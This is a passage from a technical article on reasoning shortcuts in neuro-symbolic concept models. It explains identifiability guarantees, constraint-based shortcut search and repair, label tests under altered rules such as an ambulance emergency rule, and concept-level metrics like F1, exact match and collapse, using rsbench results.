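For probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues prove that under their two assumptions, a task without deterministic shortcuts also has no uncertain ones, in which the extractor spreads its probability over several combinations. Every optimal extractor is then a weighted average of deterministic optimal ones, so if the intended solution is the only deterministic optimal extractor, it is the only optimal extractor of any kind.

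*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* extends the guarantee to other inference layers that satisfy a condition called *extremality*. The condition covers cases where an extractor divides its probability between two concept combinations that lead to different labels. The model's highest label probability must then be lower than it would be with whichever of the two combinations gives the higher value alone.

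A proof by contradiction shows why this is enough. Suppose an uncertain extractor fits the labels perfectly although the task has no deterministic shortcuts. If every combination it gives nonzero probability for some input had the correct label, an extractor that always chose one of the wrong combinations among them would be a deterministic shortcut. The task has none, so at least one of these combinations must have a different label. By extremality, the model then gives the correct label a probability below 1, which contradicts the perfect fit.

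Probabilistic layers satisfy the condition when the rules assign labels with certainty, but the fuzzy "or" that adds two values and caps the sum at 1 does not. If an extractor gives equal probability to "neither" and "both", each object gets a value of 0.5. The capped sum is then 1, so the model predicts "stop" with full confidence even though "neither" implies "go".

Random labels can also break the guarantee. Suppose a road can be clear, partly blocked or blocked, and the recorded label is "stop" in 0%, 50% and 100% of those frames, respectively. Each value has a different probability of "stop", so the only deterministic remapping that fits the labels is the intended one. But an extractor that outputs "clear" or "blocked" with equal probability for every partly blocked road predicts "stop" with probability 0.5. It fits the labels perfectly but never identifies a partly blocked road correctly.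 The 10% label noise in the running example does not cause this problem, because any mixture that includes "neither" gives "stop" a probability below 0.9.

### When the labels are only nearly right

These guarantees hold at the optimum, but trained models make mistakes. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues study how label error relates to concept error more generally, and their results appear at first to disagree about addition.

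Knowledge complexity is the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out. It reaches its maximum for y = 2a + b. For the sum of two digits, with all 100 pairs equally common, it is 93.3, below the maximum of 99, so by Yang and colleagues' theorem even perfect labels put no limit on the concept loss. But by Wang and colleagues' result, the concept error for digit sums must shrink as the label error does.

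The two results assume different extractors. Yang and colleagues allow an extractor that processes both images together. It could swap the digits in every pair, reading a 3 and a 4 as a 4 and a 3, and still get every sum right. Wang and colleagues assume that the same network processes each image separately, which makes the swap impossible.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues call a rule *k-unambiguous* if it meets Wang and colleagues' condition that repeating a value k times gives a different label for each value. Two-bit XOR fails this condition, but three-bit XOR meets it because 000 and 111 have different labels. This matches the last column of the table above, where two remappings fit two-bit XOR and one fits three-bit XOR.

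The square root in the bound for two digits comes from pairs in which the network makes the same mistake twice. Let e be the probability that an image shows a 3 and the network reads it as an 8. If the two images are drawn independently, the probability that both show a 3 and are read as an 8 is e². The network then predicts a sum of 16 instead of 6, so the label error is at least e². This means e is at most the square root of the label error.

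The argument works only if the data includes pairs of equal digits. The task with separate even and odd sums never pairs a digit with itself, so this bound does not apply to it, and the task does have shortcuts.

### Searching for a single shortcut

To certify a task, it is enough to show that no shortcut exists, and a full count is unnecessary. Akihiro Takemura, Katsumi Inoue and Masaaki Nishino describe a way to do this in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, which they published at the 2026 conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning. An engineer supplies the concept values, the intended mapping and a list of constraints such as "the readings of 2 and 3 must add up to 5". The procedure has three steps:

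1. Check that the intended mapping satisfies all the constraints, and report an error if it does not.
2. Exclude the intended mapping and search for any other mapping that satisfies them.
3. If there is none, declare the task free of shortcuts. Otherwise, list the mappings found.

The search uses answer set programming, in which a person writes down the conditions a solution must meet and a solver finds every solution.

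A quicker test would be to swap two values at a time and check that every swap breaks a constraint. The three researchers prove that every shortcut-free task passes this test, provided that each value has its own reading. However, some tasks with shortcuts pass too. Suppose there are three symbols, 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require the second to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, counting 0 as the successor of 2. Swapping any two readings breaks a constraint, but reading the symbols as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 satisfies them all. The test also misses the shortcut that adds 5 to every digit, because that shortcut makes five swaps at once.

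Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A given shortcut can be checked quickly against the constraints, but ruling out all shortcuts can require searching a huge number of mappings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves the hardness by turning any logical formula into a task whose shortcuts correspond one to one to the formula's solutions, so the task is free of shortcuts exactly when the formula has no solution. The same construction shows that counting shortcuts is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula.

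If the search finds shortcuts, a repair algorithm adds constraints until none remain. It takes one shortcut, finds a value that the shortcut misreads, adds a constraint that requires the correct reading of that value, and searches again. In one example, the model reads the digits 0 to 3, and no two share a reading. The only other constraints are that the readings of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do those of 1 and 2. Eight mappings satisfy these constraints. Requiring the model to read 1 as 1 also determines the reading of 2 and leaves two mappings. Also requiring it to read 0 as 0 leaves only the intended mapping.

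Each round removes at least one shortcut and never removes the intended mapping, so the algorithm always finishes. It may add more constraints than necessary, and finding the smallest sufficient set from a list of candidates is NP-hard. The added constraints also require annotation. For example, "read 1 as 1" is not a rule about labels, so someone has to annotate images of a 1 to enforce it during training.

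The three researchers tried both algorithms on eight tasks from rsbench. The search stopped after 10,000 mappings and took less than 0.6 seconds each time. The last column shows how many readings the repair algorithm had to fix when mappings could give several values the same reading.

| Task | Readings to determine | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Readings fixed by repair |
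|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four sums with digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Even and odd digit sums | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Equations with digits | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Objects in 3D scenes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Synthetic driving scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

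The second row shows that the default setting can miss shortcuts because it considers only one-to-one mappings. It finds none in the small addition task from the BEARS experiments, where trained models did learn shortcuts. Both of the task's shortcuts give two digits the same reading, so a one-to-one search cannot find them. It would also miss the merged solution in the running example. The researchers defend the restriction as natural for classification, but ordinary training on labels does not enforce it.

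For BDD-OIA, the repair algorithm had to fix all 21 readings, so the rules alone determined none of them. In the two failures, the algorithm did not finish within 100 rounds, even though 8 or 21 should always be enough because each round fixes a reading that was still open. The cause may be how the researchers encoded these tasks.

The figures for the last four tasks also come from two to eight made-up examples per task rather than the full datasets. Adding examples can only remove shortcuts, so a count of zero would have been conclusive, but a large count is not because the full data might exclude many of the mappings.

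### When the rules or the support are unknown

All these checks start from written rules. A concept bottleneck model learns its inference layer, so there is no fixed rule to check before training. Written rules can also be wrong. If drivers in the dashcam data also stop for cyclists but the rules don't mention cyclists, the count describes a different task than the one the model is learning. The search procedure reports an error if the intended mapping contradicts a constraint, but a missing rule may not cause a contradiction.

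The support is often harder to determine than the rules, because listing the concept combinations that occur in a dataset requires concept annotations, and neuro-symbolic predictors usually train without them. Assuming that every combination occurs can hide shortcuts. With one network for both images, addition has no shortcuts if all 100 pairs of digits occur, but it has 35 if only the eight even and odd sums do. It is safer to count only the combinations known to occur, because if these rule out every shortcut, the full data does too.

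Even a correct count of the remappings that fit the labels doesn't show which one a particular model has learned. Many remappings fit the addition task when the extractor sees both digits at once, but about one in six of the near-optimal Semantic Loss models still avoided a shortcut. A count of one guarantees correct concepts only for models that fit the labels almost perfectly. A BDD-OIA model with a macro F1 of 72% could have poor concepts even if its task had no shortcuts.

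## Label tests under new rules and new combinations of concepts

The swapped solution scores the same as the intended one because the stopping rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. Labels can expose such a shortcut under a rule that treats them differently. The evaluator keeps the trained concept extractor, applies the new rule to its concept predictions and checks the resulting labels. For some shortcuts, the evaluator can keep the old rule and just test combinations of concepts that were missing from the training data.

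### An emergency rule for the dashcam frames

Marconato and colleagues introduced the ambulance example in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Suppose the dashcam extractor is used in an ambulance, where the rule in an emergency is to stop only for pedestrians. This example leaves out the label noise, so the correct label is always the one the rule gives for the true concepts.

| What the frame shows | Frames | Correct label | Intended solution | Swapped solution | Merged solution |
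|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | 30 | go | go | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | 20 | stop | stop | go | go |
| Both | 10 | stop | stop | stop | go |
| **Correct labels** | | | **100%** | **50%** | **70%** |

Under the original rule, all three would score 100% without noise. The test also corrects a misleading earlier ranking. The extractor that missed two lone pedestrians but read the other 98 frames correctly had worse label scores than the swapped solution, but under the emergency rule it gets 98% of the labels right.

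The size of the fall in accuracy doesn't reliably show how dangerous the concepts are. The merged solution is more accurate than the swapped one only because it always answers "go", which is correct for 70 of the 100 frames. It fails to stop in all 30 frames with a pedestrian, whereas the swapped solution stops in ten of them. The swapped solution has the higher macro F1, at 0.45 compared with 0.41 for the merged one.

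Two shortcuts can get the same score while making opposite mistakes. A mirror image of the merged solution reports a pedestrian for either object and never reports a red light. It also scores 70%, but all 30 of its mistakes are unnecessary stops at red lights. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* describes shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry of the rules as the same failure, which an evaluation can treat as one. That is reasonable under the original rule, but the emergency rule lacks the symmetry, so it matters a great deal which of the two shortcuts the ambulance has learned.

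### The ambulance test on synthetic scenes

BDD-OIA is a fixed set of real photographs, so it is hard to control what a test under changed conditions contains. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore included a synthetic counterpart, SDD-OIA, in their 2024 benchmark suite. It has the same four actions, the same 21 concepts and, by default, the same rules. A generator first samples the actions with equal probability. It then selects concepts that lead to those actions and objects that fit the concepts, and renders a 3D traffic scene from the car's point of view. Because the concepts in every image are known, the correct label can be computed under any rule. The dataset has 6,820 images for training, 1,464 each for validation and ordinary testing, and 1,000 for testing under changed conditions.

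The changed test adds a variable for an emergency. In an emergency, different rules for stopping and turning apply, and the vehicle may cross red lights. Otherwise, the original rules apply.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared five kinds of model by their macro F1 on the four actions, averaged over ten random starting points. Two models, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, use written rules. A third, the concept bottleneck model, received about 700 examples annotated for nine safety-relevant concepts, such as red lights and people. The other two predict the actions without an explicit concept layer. One is a plain neural network, and the other is a small network on top of CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures.

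| Model | Original rules | Emergency rules | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Plain network | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Every model got worse, and the plain network fell from first place to fourth. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 0.2 under both sets of rules.

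The last column does not rank the models by concept quality. CLIP drops least but has the lowest concept score of the five, a macro F1 of 0.43. The concept bottleneck model has the highest, 0.61, but drops more than CLIP or Logic Tensor Networks.

Part of the explanation is that the test was not really the same for all five models. The plain network and CLIP predict actions directly from the image, so they have no rule to replace, and their scores cannot show how the old concepts work under a new rule. Their concept scores are also less certain, because Bortolotti and colleagues obtained them by training simple classifiers to find each concept in the network's internal activations. They warn that this method can underestimate what the network has learned.

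DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are easier to compare because both have replaceable rules. Their concept scores are close, at 0.49 and 0.46, yet DeepProbLog's label score drops by almost twice as much. This can happen when models make different mistakes on the same inputs, such as the 20 dashcam frames with a lone pedestrian. If those are the only frames misread, an extractor that outputs a red light instead of the pedestrian loses 20 points under the emergency rule, while one that outputs both loses nothing. The loss depends on which concepts a model confuses and how often that confusion changes the label under the new rule.

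### Combinations missing from training

Some shortcuts fit the labels only because the training data has gaps. In the addition task that never pairs an even digit with an odd one, for example, one shortcut adds 5 to every digit and drops the tens. Testing the same rule on mixed pairs exposes this shortcut. Given 4 + 3, a model that uses it reads the digits as 9 and 8 and answers 17 instead of 7.

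Even this test reveals the model's error on only about half of the digit pairs. The shortcut changes a sum by 10 if both digits are below 5 or both are 5 or more. Otherwise, one digit goes up by 5, the other goes down by 5, and the sum stays the same. The shortcut gives the correct sum for 13 of the 25 ways to pair an even digit with an odd one, so the model would score 52% on the labels despite misreading every digit.

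New combinations cannot expose the swapped solution, which needs no gap in the data.

Longer inputs can also create new combinations, but a test on larger problems is not automatically stricter. A network that learned two-bit XOR while reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every answer wrong with three bits but every answer right with four.

Marra and colleagues (2026) report encouraging results from tests of this kind. Models trained with neural and symbolic parts together did better than purely neural ones when the numbers in an addition task became longer and when the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, had more disks than in training. These comparisons show which kind of model transfers better, but a model can beat a neural baseline and still misread some digits.

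A model can also fail a test for reasons other than a shortcut. Marra and colleagues call for research on how such gains depend on whether the encoded knowledge holds in the new setting. If real ambulance drivers also brake for crossing traffic, the rule "stop only for pedestrians" is incomplete, and a model that learned the intended concepts will fail a test based on what those drivers did. The extractor may also generalise badly. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues note that an expressive extractor might fit the annotations for every combination it has seen and still get the remaining ones wrong. Such a model has learned the right concepts for familiar scenes, and training it on more varied images may be enough to fix the problem.

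### How ordinary shortcuts differ

An ordinary shortcut, the kind machine-learning researchers usually mean, relies on a *spurious feature*, which accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Examples in Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper include watermarks, image backgrounds and text printed on X-ray scans. A dashcam model might learn to stop whenever the car ahead shows its brake lights. It would then drive through a red light on an empty road, and its label would be wrong under the original rule. To find the problem, an evaluator only needs test images in which the correlation no longer holds.

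Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, 2026) ran such a test on recordings of everyday sounds. They chose five target sounds and paired each with a companion sound that often occurs with it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the companion and another on target clips that did not, then tested both classifiers on both kinds of clip. The clips of the other four sounds were the same throughout, so any difference between a classifier's two test results comes from the target clips. The score is the average of the recall for the target sound and the recall for everything else.

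| Target and companion | Trained with companion, tested with it | Trained with companion, tested without it | Trained without companion, tested with it | Trained without companion, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
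| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

The classifiers trained with a companion sound did significantly worse without it in four of the five pairs, the exception being the dog classifier. This drop could be found only by testing on clips without the companion sound. The applause classifier that had learned to rely on laughter has the best score in the table when the test clips contain laughter.

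The last two columns show how much of each fall is due to the shortcut. For liquid, the classifier trained without the companion scores the same on both tests, so the other classifier's whole fall of 0.268 appears to come from relying on speech. For birds, the classifier that never trained on windy bird clips also scores 0.083 lower on the clips without wind. Those clips are probably harder, which could account for almost half of the other classifier's fall of 0.176.

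Whoever builds such a test must already suspect the right feature, so Bolaños and colleagues propose a way to find candidates. Their method selects the moments in each clip that most affect the classifier's decision, has six audio-language models describe them, and keeps the descriptions that at least three of the models agree on. The method identified the companion sound for three of the four learned shortcuts. For the birds, it produced only "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to recognise the sound as wind.

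*Worst-group accuracy* applies the same idea within one test set. The evaluator divides the examples by label and suspected feature, then reports the accuracy of the worst group, which here might be applause without laughter. This exposes reliance on a spurious feature because the correlation between feature and label fails in some group. The swapped solution responds to the right objects and doesn't rely on such a correlation, so this metric won't detect it.

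The observation that different models can have equal test scores predates research on reasoning shortcuts. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They found that models differing only in random seed could have the same held-out score but behave differently under conditions closer to real use. Their examples included medical imaging and language processing. New inputs were enough to distinguish those models, but the swapped and intended solutions give the same labels on new inputs unless the rule changes.

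### What a passed test rules out

A model that passes a test under a new rule may still be using a shortcut. Suppose the new rule is to sound the horn when a frame shows both a pedestrian and a red light. The swapped solution gets every label right because exchanging the two concepts doesn't change the label under this rule, just as it didn't under the original one. The merged solution never reports both concepts in the same frame, so it gets the label wrong in ten frames.

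The emergency rule is more demanding, but it does not settle everything either. Of the 27 concept remappings that fit the original rule, those that also fit the emergency rule must meet these conditions:

- "Neither" stays "neither", the only combination for which the original rule gives "go".
- "Red light only" stays the same, since no other combination gives "stop" under the original rule and "go" under the new one.
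- "Pedestrian only" and "both" can each become either of the two, because both rules give "stop" for both of them.

This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 remappings, three of which are shortcuts. All three recognise pedestrians perfectly, but when a pedestrian is present they can report a nonexistent red light or miss a real one, because neither rule depends on the light in that case. A third rule, to stop only for red lights, would expose all three.

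For the general case, Marconato and colleagues (2023) prove that training a model on several tasks with the same concepts has the same deterministic optima as training it on a single task that requires all their rules to hold. A remapping must satisfy every rule to remain an optimum, so each new task can remove shortcuts but never add any. The same reasoning applies to testing a model under additional rules.

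How much a second task helps depends on the task. The small example in the first section had one image each of the digits 4, 5, 3 and 2, with the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The table shows how many ways of reading the four images fit each set of labels. The comparison label records whether the first digit of a pair is larger than the second.

| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit | Shortcuts among them |
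|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 59 |
| Sum and comparison | 15 | 14 |
| Product | 8 | 7 |
| Sum and product | 4 | 3 |
| Sum, product and comparison | 1 | 0 |

A sum and a product together determine which two numbers are present but not their order. A model that reads the 4 as a 5 and the 5 as a 4 therefore still gets 9 and 20, and it can swap the 2 and the 3 in the same way. Marconato and colleagues overlook this symmetry when they use this example in their overview and state that only the intended reading gives both the right sums and the right products. The comparison adds the order, so the three labels together leave only the intended reading.

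Marconato and colleagues also trained three types of predictor on only the products in their task with the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The label F1 was at least 98% for every type, but the concept F1 was 38% for DeepProbLog, 76% for the Semantic Loss and 78% for Logic Tensor Networks. A model must read 0 correctly to get both 0 × 1 = 0 and 1 × 3 = 3 right. The 2 appears only in 0 × 2 = 0, where reading it as any other digit gives the same product, and neither the Semantic Loss models nor the Logic Tensor Networks ever read it correctly. When the models were trained on both sums and products, the concept F1 was above 98% for all three types.

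In that experiment, the second task was part of the training. An evaluator can instead hold it back and apply the multiplication rule to the output of an extractor trained only on sums. Once a model has trained on the products, predicting them correctly is no longer evidence that it learned anything the products don't determine.

Most of the work in these tests is obtaining correct labels under the new rule. For the dashcam frames, the emergency label is "stop" exactly when there is a pedestrian, so labeling the frames amounts to annotating pedestrians. The scores of 100%, 50% and 70% are the accuracies of the three pedestrian concepts. The test takes little extra work if the labels already exist for another reason, such as when a generator rendered the scenes or an ambulance service recorded when its drivers stopped.

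## Comparing predicted concepts with annotations

Anyone who has recorded which dashcam frames contain a pedestrian, as the emergency test requires, can skip the new rule and compare these records with the extractor's own pedestrian predictions. This is the most direct check for a reasoning shortcut, and it has three steps:

1. Take inputs that played no part in training, and annotate which concepts are true of each one.
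2. Run the concept extractor on these inputs and turn its probabilities into definite predictions, for example by counting a concept as present when its probability is above 0.5.
3. Compare the predictions with the annotations and summarise the differences.

Collecting the annotations takes the most effort, and the next section covers how many are needed and where they can come from. The summary in step 3 also needs care, because some common scores make a shortcut look much better than it is, and one gives the swapped solution a perfect result.

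### Scores for the running example

*Per-concept accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the prediction of one concept matches its annotation. The swapped solution predicts the red light and the pedestrian correctly only in frames that show neither object or both. These are 40 + 10 = 50 of the 100 frames, so its accuracy is 50% for each concept.

*Concept F1* uses the same formula as label F1, with "present" as the class. For the swapped solution's red light, the true positives are the 10 frames with both objects, the false positives are the 20 lone pedestrians, and the false negatives are the 30 lone red lights:

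F1 = (2 × 10) / (2 × 10 + 20 + 30) = 0.286

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each concept. *Exact match* is stricter, since it counts an input as correct only if all of its concepts are predicted correctly.

*Concept collapse*, one of the metrics in rsbench, ignores whether individual predictions are right. It measures how much of the available vocabulary a model uses:

collapse = 1 − p / m

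Here m is the number of possible concept combinations and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations. The merged solution outputs only "neither" and "red light only", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

| Score | Intended solution | Swapped solution | Merged solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, red light | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy, pedestrian | 100% | 50% | 70% |
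| F1, red light | 1 | 0.286 | 0.8 |
| F1, pedestrian | 1 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.4 |
| Exact match | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Collapse (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every score except collapse distinguishes both shortcuts from the intended solution, which no label-level metric could do. Collapse detects the merged solution but not the swapped one, because the swapped solution uses all four combinations, though for the wrong inputs.

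The merged solution scores higher than the swapped one on accuracy, macro F1 and exact match. For someone who wants to repair the model, however, the swapped solution is better, because only the swap can be undone. The merged solution's macro F1 of 0.4 also hides the difference between a usable red-light concept and a pedestrian concept that never fires, so each concept's score is worth reporting alongside the average.

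### Reading a confusion matrix

A *confusion matrix* shows which mistakes a model makes. Each row is a true combination, each column a predicted one, and each cell counts the frames. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. For the swapped solution, the matrix is:

| True combination | Predicted neither | Predicted red light only | Predicted pedestrian only | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
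| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For the merged solution, it is:

| True combination | Predicted neither | Predicted red light only | Predicted pedestrian only | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light only | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

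In the first matrix, two rows are swapped. In the second, three rows share a column and two columns are empty. Collapse is the share of empty columns. If the extractor were merely poor at recognizing concepts, its errors would be scattered along each row instead of concentrated in one wrong cell.

A full matrix is practical only for a few concepts. The 21 concepts of BDD-OIA have 2²¹ combinations, about two million. A separate two-by-two table for each concept is small enough, but it would not reveal a swap. The table for the swapped solution's red light would show 20 false positives and 30 false negatives, but not what the false positives have in common. To find that out, the evaluator has to compare each predicted concept with every true concept. This comparison shows that the predicted "red light" is present in exactly the 30 frames that contain a pedestrian. The overview by Marconato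 and colleagues shows the swap in a grid of these comparisons, where the row for a true red light has its only 1 in the column for a predicted pedestrian. A grid for 21 concepts has 441 pairs to check.

### Where collapse goes wrong

Collapse doesn't detect swaps, and on real data a model can also improve its score by making more kinds of mistakes. This is because, when some combinations never occur in the test set, Bortolotti and colleagues define m as the number of combinations that either occur or are predicted. Suppose 100 combinations occur and a model predicts only 10 of them, so its collapse is 0.9. If a second model predicts the same 10 and also 90 combinations that never occur, then p, the number of distinct combinations it predicts, is 100, m is 190, and its collapse is 0.47.

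A combination also counts as used if the model predicts it only once. If the merged solution predicted a lone pedestrian in just one of the 100 frames, its collapse would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Such accidental predictions are more likely to occur in a larger test set.

Two supplementary experiments in rsbench show that low collapse does not guarantee accurate concepts. In one, a model receives eight handwritten digits and must say whether the first four satisfy an addition equation and the other four a multiplication equation. DeepProbLog had a near-perfect collapse of 0.01 but read only 11% of the digits correctly, about the same as guessing.

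The other experiment used the XOR of four bits. DeepProbLog reached a label F1 of 0.99 with a concept accuracy of 0.51 and, again, a collapse of 0.01. Bortolotti and colleagues take the accuracy of about 50% as a sign that the model favored neither the intended solution nor the shortcut. But each bit had its own network, and XOR stays the same when an even number of bits flip, so eight remappings fit the labels. One flips nothing and gives a concept accuracy of 100%, one flips all four bits and gives 0%, and six flip two bits and give 50%. If the runs had been divided between the 100% and 0% remappings, the standard deviation would have been around 0.5, but it was 0.06 over five random seeds. Most runs probably flipped exactly two bits, which means that two concepts were nearly perfect and the other two nearly perfectly inverted, giving about the same average accuracy as random guessing.

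### Rare concepts and useful baselines

Accuracy is misleading when a concept is rare. If 5% of frames contain a stop sign, a model that never predicts one is 95% accurate, but its F1 score is 0 because it has no true positives.

The same effect can hide a swap. Suppose the dashcam films a quiet road, and out of 100 frames, 90 show neither object, 6 show only a red light and 4 show only a pedestrian. The same swapped solution now scores 90% on each concept and on exact match, although it mislabels every object. Both F1 scores are 0.

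F1 also has a weakness with rare concepts because its value then depends on very few examples. In the stop-sign example, five of the 100 frames are positive. If the model detects one of them without false alarms, its F1 rises from 0 to 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33, so a difference of that size between two models could come from a single frame.

There is also no fixed value of F1 that corresponds to knowing nothing. For a concept present in a share q of the inputs, a model that always answers "present" scores

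F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

In the running example, an extractor that reports both objects in every frame would have an F1 of 0.571 for red lights and 0.462 for pedestrians. Its macro F1 would be 0.516, higher than that of both shortcuts, although it ignores the image. It would fail label-level testing because it makes the car stop all the time. A concept F1 of 0.5 may be good for a rare concept but worthless for a common one, so it helps to report each concept's F1 next to the score of a constant answer.

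Papers also differ in which F1 scores they average. For the driving tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues compute F1 for "present" only and average it over the 21 concepts. Some evaluations instead average the F1 scores for "present" and "absent". The model that never reports a stop sign has an F1 of 0.974 for "absent", so it would score 0 under the first convention and 0.49 under the second.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

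Exact match has a useful relationship to label accuracy. If the rules are correct and the model computes its label from its concepts, then every input whose concepts are all right also gets the right label. The difference

label accuracy − exact match

is therefore the share of inputs where the model reached the right label with at least one wrong concept. Without label noise, it is 50 percentage points for the swapped solution and 30 for the merged one.

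In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) report both quantities for a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with seven billion parameters, to name the digits or shapes in an image, and then applied the rules exactly. Their "concept accuracy" is evidently exact match, since they note that label accuracy can never be lower. The table gives the results for the largest images in each of three tasks, generated with rsbench.

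| Task | Exact match | Label accuracy | Right label with a wrong concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two multi-digit numbers | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| XOR of seven bits | 48.8% | 60.3% | 11.5% |
| Do all objects of the same shape have the same colour? | 62.4% | 92.2% | 29.8% |

The last figure cannot reflect a shortcut in the usual sense, although it looks like a large one, because this model was never trained on the labels and so nothing pushed it towards concepts that preserve them. It made ordinary perception errors, many of which did not change the answer under the rule. For example, once two circles differ in colour, the answer is "no" regardless of how the model classifies the other five objects. In addition, by contrast, one misread digit nearly always changes the sum. A gap between the two scores shows that label accuracy overstates the quality of the concepts, but a confusion matrix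 is needed to tell whether the errors follow a pattern.

Exact match also becomes very strict as the number of concepts grows. On SDD-OIA, the synthetic driving scenes with 21 concepts, the same model had an exact match of 0%. After Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the concept annotations of the training images, exact match rose to 37.3%. If errors in different concepts were independent, 37.3% would correspond to about 95% accuracy on each concept (0.954²¹ ≈ 0.37). Under the same assumption, a model with 80% accuracy on each concept would get all 21 right in fewer than 1% of images, so the original 0% is hard to interpret.

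### Five kinds of model on the rsbench tasks

The 2024 rsbench study has the broadest comparison of concept scores. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the five kinds of model from the ambulance test on two further tasks, with ten random seeds each. MNAdd-EvenOdd is the addition task whose eight sums never pair an even digit with an odd one. In Kand-Logic, the model sees images of coloured shapes and must decide whether they share a pattern. Only the concept bottleneck model received concept annotations. It had just 100 examples covering the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9 for MNAdd-EvenOdd, and just 20 covering red, squares and circles for Kand-Logic. The table shows averages over the seeds.

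| Model | EvenOdd: label F1 | EvenOdd: concept F1 | EvenOdd: collapse | Kand-Logic: label F1 | Kand-Logic: concept F1 | Kand-Logic: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
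| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

DeepProbLog's result on MNAdd-EvenOdd is a clear case of a reasoning shortcut. DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right, but its concept F1 was 0.06, below the score of about 0.10 expected from guessing digits at random. A model that could not distinguish the digits would get the sums wrong too, so DeepProbLog must be misreading the digits systematically.

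The collapse scores also suggest which misreadings some models had learned. A collapse of 0.70 means that a model uses three of the ten digits. When one network reads both digits, 36 remappings fit this task, and exactly two of them use only three digits. One maps every image to 2, 4 or 6, and the other to 3, 5 or 7. Both get all ten digits wrong. Logic Tensor Networks had an average collapse of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a concept F1 close to 0, so their concepts look much like one of these two remappings. The match is not exact, because their label F1 of 0.66 shows that they did not fit the sums perfectly.

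On Kand-Logic, label scores and concept scores rank the five models in nearly opposite orders. CLIP has the best label F1, at 0.99, but its concept F1 is only 0.32. Colour and shape each have three possible values, so guessing would give about 0.33. The concept bottleneck model has the best concept scores and by far the worst label scores. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its poor label scores to its inference layer, which can only add up weighted concepts and is too simple for the pattern. Choosing a model by label F1 would therefore rule out the one that learned the most about colours and shapes.

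Even so, the bottleneck model's lead may be mostly limited to the digits it had annotations for. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, it was trained with annotated examples of four of the ten digits. If it identified those four perfectly and got the other six wrong, its macro F1 could reach 0.40, not far below the 0.44 it achieved. Separate scores for annotated and unannotated digits would show whether it had learned anything about the other six.

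On the driving scenes of SDD-OIA, CLIP had the best (lowest) collapse score but also the lowest concept F1. Its collapse was 0.23, compared with 0.86 for DeepProbLog, and its F1 was 0.43, compared with a high of 0.61 for the concept bottleneck model.

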